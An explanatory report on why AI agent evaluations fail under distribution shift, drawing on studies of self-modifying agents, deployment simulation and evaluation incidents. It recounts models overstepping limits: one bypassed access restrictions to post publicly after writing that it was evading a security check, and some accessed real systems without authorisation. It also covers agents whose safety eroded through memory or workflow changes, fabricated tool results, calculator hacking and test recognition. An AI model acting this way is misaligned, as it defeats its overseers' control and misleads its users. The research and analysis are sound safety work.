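In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The contest's instructions call for public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after an hour of work, got past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they met the same restrictions.

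OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs. Longer runs can therefore raise the failure rate both by taking the agent into new situations and by making it less likely to follow its original instructions there. OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from the observed failures and trained the model to retain instructions. It reports that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, and argues that evaluations should match the distribution and length of real runs.

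OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so its account shows that these failures occur but not how often. At least one was deliberate rather than a misunderstanding, since the model wrote in another task that it was working around a security check. Even so, OpenAI attributes the gap in its testing to having designed its evaluations for shorter runs, and does not report that the model had recognised those evaluations and behaved better in them.

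### New tools and more room to work

A new tool can expose an agent to situations that previously had zero probability. For example, an agent that is given email can start to receive angry replies, automatic responses and messages from fraudsters. Like the photographs of receipts, these inputs are untested, so they add their whole share of use to the bound.

Changing the harness can have a similar effect without adding a tool. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies playbooks, short sets of instructions that a stronger model writes after reviewing an agent's past runs. One playbook had eight rules for web research, including advice on when to stop. It came from runs with a context of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), the most text the model could take into account at once.

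The researchers then used the playbook with a context of 128,000 tokens. They compared 150 pairs of runs by Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, with and without the playbook:

| With the longer context | Without the playbook | With the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that repeated an identical query | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| Runs with at least three identical searches | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Runs that submitted an answer within ten tool calls | 78.0% | 30.0% |

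With the shorter context, the corresponding changes were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise in repeated queries therefore came from adding the playbook in the longer context, not from lengthening the context alone. In one example, the agent with the playbook found its answer in three tool calls with the shorter context, but made 100 calls with the longer one, most of them slight variations of the same search.

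A test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Accuracy was 45.3% without the playbook and 46.7% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but the average number of tool calls rose from 10.4 to 24.7.

When the researchers derived a new playbook from the target setting itself, the average rose further, to 36.1 calls. This is evidence that stopping advice suited to the shorter context but not the longer one is not the full explanation. A second model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, changed much less when it used the original playbook with the longer context. Lin and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory because it centres on one playbook and 100 public questions, and they do not claim to know the mechanism. The result is good evidence that a harness needs new tests after such a change, but it tells us little about how often the change causes problems.

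### A simulation with a live internet connection

Testers can also give an agent a tool without knowing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

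Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. In five of the six, the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its fictional target. In four of those five, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. If the exercises had worked as planned, the models would have had less reason to look elsewhere, so a few smooth trial runs might not have exposed the open connection.

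The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs but never stopped because of it. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

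Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate depends both on how often the exercises brought a model into contact with a real system and on how likely the model was to attack the system when it did. That likelihood can't be estimated from the six runs, because Anthropic selected them for having ended in unauthorised access.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it grants that the line between the two is not sharp. It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The false prompt clearly contributed, but a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that such behaviour can occur without a hidden connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in that test,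 where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards in both cases, so neither result shows how often the product that customers use would fail.

These incidents are close to strategic behaviour, because what the models did depended partly on whether they thought the situation was a test. But the models behaved badly because they mistook a real situation for a test after the testers had told them it was one, whereas the usual concern is that a system behaves well because it recognises a test.

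### Effects that outlast a run

An agent's changes to the world can also affect later runs, including those of other agents. OpenAI soon withdrew its model's public submission to the NanoGPT contest, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The company Prime Intellect was evaluating Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, and Claude found the submission, used its ideas and credited them. An unplanned action by OpenAI's model had therefore changed the inputs in a test of another company's model.

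Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* describes a similar case within AISI's test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

Runs that share such traces are no longer independent tests. In a sealed environment, a tester can make the runs independent by restoring the original state before each one, but then every test starts in an environment that the agent's earlier work has not changed.

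In use, an agent's effects on its environment accumulate. Suppose an agent maintains a company's shared documents, and 1% of its runs leave an uncorrected error in them. After 100 runs, there is a 63% chance that the documents contain at least one such error, which the agent will treat as fact in later runs. Its failure rate could rise over the months even if the model, its tools and the users' requests stayed the same. To measure this, a tester would need to run the agent many times in one environment without resetting it between runs.

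### When training favours a shift

The changes in inputs described so far are side effects of the agent's work. Such changes can also improve the system's score, in which case training may favour them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, as in performative prediction. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

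Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it hidden if the system would learn that behaviour no more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, which the system may or may not then learn to pursue.

One of their experiments reduces the problem to predicting two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less at the next step and becomes easier to predict. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives a total average squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

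Ordinary training did not produce this shortcut, because it adjusts each prediction according to its immediate error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It ranked the learners by their error at the end of each interval, after the benefits of earlier predictions had appeared. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 therefore ranked higher and were copied, although the measure of performance was the same.

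In a simulated news service, recommenders trained in this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and more strongly. At the same level of performance, they also caused larger changes in who used the service. Because the researchers built the simulation so that some shift would happen in any case, the results show that the training method can increase the shift, but not that real news services behave like this.

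This case is close to strategic behaviour. It still counts as non-strategic under the definition used for strategic shift, because selection among random variations was enough to produce it, and the learners did not need to recognise a test, form a plan or mislead anyone. But selection favoured changes in inputs that improved the score. A developer who watched only prediction error would see an improvement, and a test on a fixed dataset would not reveal the shift, because predictions cannot change data that has already been collected.

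Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it caused. Context swapping removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service.

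## What earlier tests are worth after an agent modifies itself

Some agents change themselves as they work by saving notes for later tasks, writing new tools, rewriting their own prompts or retraining their own model. Each change can make earlier test results less informative, both because the tests measured an earlier version of the agent and because the new version may receive different tasks.

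Suppose a support agent fails on 1% of routine questions and 10% of disputes, and disputes make up 20% of its work. Its failure probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. The agent then rewrites its prompt, and its failure rate on disputes falls to 8%. With the old mix of tasks, it would now fail on 2.4% of them. But customers notice the improvement and bring it more disputes, until disputes make up 40% of its work. Its failure probability is then 3.8%, higher than before the rewrite.

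Let pᵢ and fᵢ be the old shares and failure rates, and p′ᵢ and f′ᵢ the new ones. The total change is the sum of two parts:

- changed agent: p′₁(f′₁ − f₁) + … + p′ₖ(f′ₖ − fₖ)
- changed tasks: (p′₁ − p₁)f₁ + … + (p′ₖ − pₖ)fₖ

In the example, the change in the agent lowers the failure probability by 0.8 percentage points, and the change in its tasks raises it by 1.8 points. Reweighting the old results corrects only for the change in tasks, so the modified agent needs new tests.

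### A rule for accepting modifications

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model) while the model stays fixed. Such an agent usually proposes modifications in response to its failures. A modification may fix those failures but break tasks that the agent used to do well.

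Each output gets a score from 0 to 1, and Z is the share of tasks on which the current agent fails. Cai and colleagues divide the tasks into failed and previously successful ones. An agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a task that it fails 30% of the time counts with weight 0.3 among the failed tasks and 0.7 among the successful ones. Two quantities then describe a modification:

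- L is the amount that the failed tasks add to the overall average score. If 20% of tasks fail and the modification raises their average score by 0.15, L is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
- δ is an upper limit on the average change, up or down, in the expected score on the previously successful tasks.

In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss. Those tasks make up 1 − Z of the total, so the average score rises by at least

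L − (1 − Z)δ

With L = 0.03, Z = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the guaranteed gain is 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.014. If the score records only success or failure, the new version gains 30 successes per 1,000 tasks and loses at most 16.

A tester has only estimates of these quantities. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two gates. The estimated gain from failed tasks must reach a threshold τ, and the estimated change on successful tasks must not exceed δ. The guaranteed gain must also stay positive after an allowance for estimation error:

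τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure share, ε_L is the margin of error for the gain, ε_Z is the margin for the failure share, and ε_D is the margin for the change on successful tasks. With τ = 0.03, ε_L = 0.005, ε_Z = 0.01 and ε_D = 0.005, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.014 to about 0.005.

Margins that small take many runs to check, because random variation between runs looks like change. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of a set of tasks. If a tester runs it three times per task, then three more times without modifying it, the two success rates for a task will differ by 0.31 on average. More runs reduce this false change. Cai and colleagues show that it averages at most 1/√(2m) with m runs of each version per task, a limit that falls to 0.02 only when m reaches 1,250.

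Their own experiment illustrates the difficulty. They generated 288 candidate modifications to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. The original validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of candidates, accepted only two. On tasks the researchers had set aside, about a third of the candidates appeared to reach the target of L ≥ 0.05 with an average change (δ) of at most 0.5 on successful tasks. Further runs confirmed that at least one of the rejected candidates was a real improvement, worth at least 0.055 on those tasks. The target was also very loose, because with δ at 0.5 and L at 0.05, the formula guarantees a gain only for an agent that already fails on more than 90% of its tasks. The researchers therefore had to measure that candidate's overall gain directly.

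The guarantee also limits only the average change. An average change of 0.02 could mean that the agent now always fails on 2% of the tasks it used to do perfectly and is unchanged on the rest. If those tasks involve deleting customer records, a gain of 14 successes per thousand does little to make up for the failures. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that limits the average change in every group of tasks above a chosen size. In the worst case, meeting this condition for every group that makes up at least 1% of the successful tasks takes on the order of 100 times as many observations.

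### Why the comparison data expire

Each time an agent adopts a modified version of itself, the tester has to collect new comparison data. The old records show which tasks the previous version failed, and the new version will fail on different ones. The old records also make the new version look better than it is, because the tester used them to choose it.

Suppose an agent proposes 20 useless modifications, and each has a 5% chance of passing validation by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing a modification that passed on the same records again would reproduce the lucky result, while testing it on new tasks would probably show that it is useless. After rejecting a modification, the tester can reuse the data only if the next proposal does not depend on them.

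If every step meets these conditions, the guaranteed gains add up over successive modifications, but so do the risks of error. To keep the total risk of adopting a harmful modification below 5% over 20 modifications, a tester can allow only a 0.25% risk for each one, which requires more data per step.

### When the tasks change as well

The guarantee so far compares two versions on the same distribution of tasks. Cai and colleagues also analyse shifts in that distribution. A shift of total variation distance η can lower the average score by at most η, so a shift of 0.02 could turn the guaranteed gain of 0.014 into a loss of up to 0.006.

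As with failure rates, the limit is lower when the agent does about equally well on all tasks. If its expected scores are never more than 0.3 apart, the same shift lowers its expected score by at most 0.006, and at least 0.008 of the gain remains. A lower score after a shift does not prove that the modification was a mistake, since the old version might have done even worse on the new tasks.

Over many modifications, the guaranteed improvement is the sum of the guaranteed gains minus the sum of the shifts in the tasks. Ten modifications that each guarantee a gain of 0.014 add up to 0.14. If the tasks shift by 0.01 each time, 0.04 is left. If they shift by 0.02 each time, the score could end up 0.06 lower than at the start. The tasks also keep shifting while the agent rejects proposals. An agent that adopts one proposal in five, with a shift of 0.005 per proposal, accumulates 0.025 of shift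 for every guaranteed gain of 0.014.

A shift that later reverses still counts in full, because the agent keeps the modifications it adopted along the way and their combined effect can be harmful. Suppose an agent's work alternates between weeks with 60% coding and 40% writing and weeks with the opposite mix. In a coding week it adopts a modification that raises its success rate on coding by 10 points and lowers it on writing by 12. Its average rises by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points. The next week it adopts a modification that raises writing by 10 points and lowers coding by 12, and its average again rises by 1.2 points. The agent is now 2 points worse at both, although each modification improved its average on that week's tasks.

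The agent may cause some of the drift itself, as in the example of the support agent that attracted more disputes. Cai and colleagues write ϱ for the distance between the tasks users bring to the old version and those they would bring to the new one, and subtract it from the guaranteed gain. If both versions carry out whole tasks during validation, the test already includes the new situations the modified agent reaches within a task, so the bound on how far a policy change can move an agent's states is not needed here. The test still doesn't account for any change in the tasks users bring.

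To use this correction, a tester needs a limit on ϱ before adopting the modification, but data on users' reactions arrive only afterwards. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and give no general way to obtain the limit. A developer could estimate one from users' reactions to earlier modifications, though that assumes the next reaction will be no larger.

The guaranteed gain shrinks further if the validation tasks never matched real use. Cai and colleagues subtract this mismatch twice, because it could make the old version look worse than it is and the new version look better. A mismatch of 0.005 therefore reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.014 to 0.004.

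They also show how to estimate the mismatch by sorting tasks into categories and comparing how often each category appears in validation and in real use. With 20 categories and 10,000 tasks from each source, their formula gives a margin of error of 0.07 at 95% confidence, five times the gain in question. A margin of 0.005 would require about two million tasks from each source. Even then, the method works only if every version's expected score varies little within each category. The formulas are conservative, and real mismatches may do less harm, but the figures show how hard it is to certify a series of small improvements.

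### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Cai and colleagues require new tests for every new version. Reliability engineers have studied how much the old version's record can contribute when there are few such tests. The question arises in nuclear plants, where a new protection system may replace one that has run for years with hardly a failure.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, begin with an old system whose failure probability per demand, p_A, is known. The new system does the same job in the same environment, and an assessor has confidence c that it fails no more often than the old one. In the worst case compatible with this belief, the new system is exactly as unreliable as the old one with probability c, and otherwise fails on every demand. Its expected failure probability is then

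c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident, the result is 0.011, eleven times the old figure. Even if the old system never failed, the result would be 0.01. The assessor's 1% doubt sets a minimum for the result, as an untested share of use would, and no amount of evidence about the old system can lower it.

Tests of the new system reduce this figure quickly, because a system that fails on every demand fails its first test. The worst case then becomes a system that fails often enough to matter but seldom enough to pass. Littlewood and colleagues review a formula for this situation, which gives the following worst-case expected failure probabilities when p_A is 0.001:

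| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.0038 |

The old record is therefore very useful to an assessor with good grounds for confidence. A hundred clean tests alone would support a 95% bound of only 3%. A bound and an expected value are different measures, but the contrast is large. The worst case stays at 0.001 or above however many clean tests follow, because the assessor believes the new system could be exactly as unreliable as the old one.

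Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old system's probable failure rates as the prior for the new one gives optimistic predictions after testing, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails on one demand in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it fails on every second demand. With the same prior for the new system, 100 clean tests practically rule out the bad case, and the expected failure probability falls to 0.001. But in the bad case, the new system might be better than the old one and fail on only one demand in 100. It would then have a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so a clean run would be much weaker evidence against the bad case, and the expected failure probability afterward would be 0.0014.

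Developers have used earlier releases to build priors for a new release's failure rate. *Estimating the failure rate of evolving software systems* (2000) combines the field record of the previous release with a description of how the new release differs from it, then updates the result with test data. The field record adds information about real use that laboratory tests may lack. The method's value depends on how well the developers can judge the effect of the differences.

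In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) apply the same reasoning to changes in the environment as well as in the system. They think the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is too strict because it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, which means discarding all past experience after even a small change. They note that small changes can radically reduce reliability, but rarely do.

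The grounds for confidence differ depending on whether the system or its inputs have changed. For a changed system, engineers might add an independent safety monitor so that the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, which makes it at least as reliable for any given mix of demands. For changed inputs, they might show that the tests contained a larger share of the difficult kinds of demand than real use does. Some doubt remains in each case, because the monitor could introduce a fault, or the engineers could be wrong about which demands are difficult.

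An assessor who relies on earlier tests of a self-modifying agent has to argue both that the modification made the agent no worse on the old tasks and that the new tasks are no harder for it. If the assessor is 95% confident of each, the confidence in both together may be only 90%. Doubt also accumulates over modifications, as drift does. With 1% doubt about each of 20 modifications, the total could reach 20%. Before any new tests, the worst-case expected failure probability would then be about 0.2, however good the original record was.

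Salako and colleagues suggest basing the degree of doubt on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. For agents that modify themselves, the available evidence comes from a few recent experiments, which give little support for a degree of doubt as low as 1%.

### Experiments on weights and workflows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself cause harm that nobody intended. They studied changes to the model's weights and to the agent's memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). For weights and workflow, they ran the same safety tests before and after the change, so differences in the results reflect a change in the system. These differences don't show whether users would bring different tasks to the new version.

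In the experiments on weights, models trained on coding or planning tasks that they had generated themselves. Safety scores fell for every model tested, even where the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers measured safety every ten steps in models that trained for 200 steps, and it declined gradually. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A separate agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but afterwards it followed such instructions and was no longer cautious about the sites.

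The workflow experiment began with an agent that wrote code in a single step. An automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to improve its results on ordinary programming problems. The best workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and combined them. The agent had refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, but now refused only 5.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

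Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to select the more detailed answer, which could also be the more harmful one. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If the three attempts were fully independent and the combining step always selected an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. That is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because one model's attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, the example shows how a seemingly harmless change can weaken safety without altering the model.

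### Experiments on memory

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies for later use. The agent was based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model. They then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

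The model's weights were the same throughout, so the notes caused the difference. The notes are an extra input to the model, but they belong to the agent and the requests were the same, so this counts as a changed system. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the notes mattered, because the agent had either its strategies or no memory at all. A control with neutral text of the same length would show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long coding context would. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

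*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also keeps the model fixed and measures attack success before and after an agent accumulates experience. *MemEvoBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that attack success drops substantially when the agent loses access to its memory. The researchers constructed that memory to represent the result of earlier experience, so the test shows that a bad memory does harm, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

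*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills, comparing 21 combinations of agent and learning method with agents that save nothing. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session (14 according to an independent judge). The agents that saved nothing caused almost no harm of this kind. Learning raised utility in 15 of the 21 combinations and harm on malicious tasks in 17, so it raised both in at least 11.

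A gate that checked only task success could therefore let many of these modifications through. Cai and colleagues' rule would have the same weakness unless its score also penalised harm. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety, and that an evaluation of a change must also check the relevant safety properties.

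In the skills experiment, an agent learned unsafe procedures from malicious tasks, so its inputs led to the change in the system. How often this would happen in use depends on how many such tasks users send and on what they send later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests memory systems in which an agent retrieves past episodes that resemble its current task, so a harmful memory may have no effect until a similar task arrives.

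A simulation by Shao and colleagues shows how a single input can change an agent. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and stored its actions and their ratings in memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers checked its safety with ten test questions. The results were stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The check at round 50 gave no warning of this. With a different sequence of customers, the collapse might have come earlier, later or not at all. One simulated run with ten questions per check is not enough to estimate how likely such a collapse is.

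Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written memories in which an undesirable shortcut had earned good ratings. Several models, including GPT-5, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models behaved unsafely without the memories. This shows that such memories can mislead an agent, but because the researchers wrote them, the test doesn't measure how often an agent would form them.

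### Experiments on tools

The results on tools are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, one after the other. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive, and might write and save a small program to do it. It then had to unpack another archive that might contain a malicious file path. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks.

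That figure has no baseline. An agent that wrote a new program for the second task might have made the same mistake just as often, so the result cannot show whether saving and reusing tools increased the risk. Running the second task alone, without the saved tool, would provide a baseline.

The unsafe behaviour had two causes. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool had a security flaw. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the checks that the new task needed. In a further example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The unchanged tool failed because it was given a new kind of input, as the Ariane 4 software was on Ariane 5.

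Agents can also take tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, creating 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69%. This experiment measures how well an agent screens a proposed modification. It does not compare the agent before and after adopting one, so it also cannot separate the effects of a changed system from those of changed inputs.

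## Forecasting behaviour from records of past use

A developer who replaces one model with another has a record of what people asked the old one, and can give those requests to the new model before release and count its failures. A random sample of recent conversations contains each kind of request in roughly the right proportion, so the developer does not have to list the kinds or estimate their probabilities. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

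### Replaying conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI applies the method to ChatGPT:

1. The researchers draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
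2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers do not yet track.
4. For each kind they do track, a grader (a language model with fixed instructions) marks the new replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

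Using the same grader for the forecast and the later measurement makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. A grader that misses half of all cases would halve both the forecast and the rate measured later, so the forecast would look just as accurate.

### Forecasts for twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

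Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how the model had behaved in use. They filed a first set before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set afterwards, so the final forecasts were not made entirely before release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

One study compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use hard prompts selected from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. With nine kinds of harmful content and three changes of model, there were 27 cases in which the rate of misbehaviour could rise or fall. In 13 of them, it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where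 no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change.

A developer does not know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16, a much smaller advantage.

The simulation did not beat the simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the truth in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, assuming no change is nearly right, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

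Five of the categories show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for tool results predicted a threefold rise that assuming no change would have missed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

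Errors of that size were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, equivalent to forecasting a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as 15 or 6.7. But before release, a developer cannot tell whether a reassuring forecast is accurate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

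The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, so old conversations can bring out a behaviour that the old model did not have. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rarer behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that their audit recognises any behaviour that comes up at least ten times.

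### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, which makes the failure rates fᵢ in the weighted sum for q wrong. For example, the replayed model's web searches may return different pages than they would in real use. The forecast can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, which makes the shares pᵢ wrong.

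After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from the effect of the conversations by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any gap between the replayed and real rates came from the environment. They also compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 had continued conversations from GPT-5.2. Only the conversations differed between the two replays, so any gap between their rates came from the conversations.

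The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the environment reduces a behaviour's estimated rate to a quarter of the true rate and the old conversations double that estimate, the forecast is half the true rate.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replayed replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this mismatch.

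The correction did not remove the problem. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations for its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, the median environment error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much. Improving a forecasting method can thus make its past results a poor guide to its current accuracy, just as modifying a program makes its past record less relevant.

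The 2.5-fold error is the more important result for profile mismatch. It suggests that when a developer replaces a model with a similar one in the same product, the mix of conversations may change too little to ruin a forecast. It is also far smaller than the worst case for the five classes of input, where a shift of ten percentage points raised the simple bound by a factor of 51. But it comes from only one change of model, and a developer who could accept five cases in 100,000 would still need a forecast of no more than two in 100,000 to allow for such an error.

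Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. In the median category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. Some of it may be due to OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might have improved their forecasts.

They do not extend their conclusion to large changes in what a model can do. People asked GPT-5.2 for things they thought it could do, and GPT-5.4 was similar enough that most of those requests still made sense. If a new model can operate a user's bank account, the old conversations contain no requests for that, and replaying more of them does not help. The data also left out conversations with attached files, business customers, and software that other companies had built on the models, so the measured shift applies only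 to ordinary chats.

### Tests that a model can tell from real use

Replayed conversations resemble real use more closely than most tests do. Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional evaluations included coding, mathematics and tests for deception.

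GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on format to judge whether a conversation was a test, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or doing school assignments.

Tests that are this easy to recognise don't match real use, even if the model has no aim to mislead. GPT-5.2 labels at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The total variation distance between the two is therefore at least 0.935, out of a maximum of 1. A shift of that size can change the failure probability by almost the full gap between the model's highest and lowest failure rates, so a model as sensitive to format as LLaMA-2-13B could do much better in the tests than in use.

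A test can give the right failure rate even if a model can recognise it as a test. If every test prompt ended with a reference number, a model could identify all of them and still fail as often as in real use. The similar figures for real and replayed conversations also do not prove that a replay is accurate. Replays of the same kind produced the large environment errors, so a difference that GPT-5.2 did not notice can still affect a failure rate.

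Recognising a test can also lead a model to behave strategically. In a group of tests for covert misbehaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. A second monitor rated these remarks as having more influence on the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in the replays.

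### Older conversations from the public

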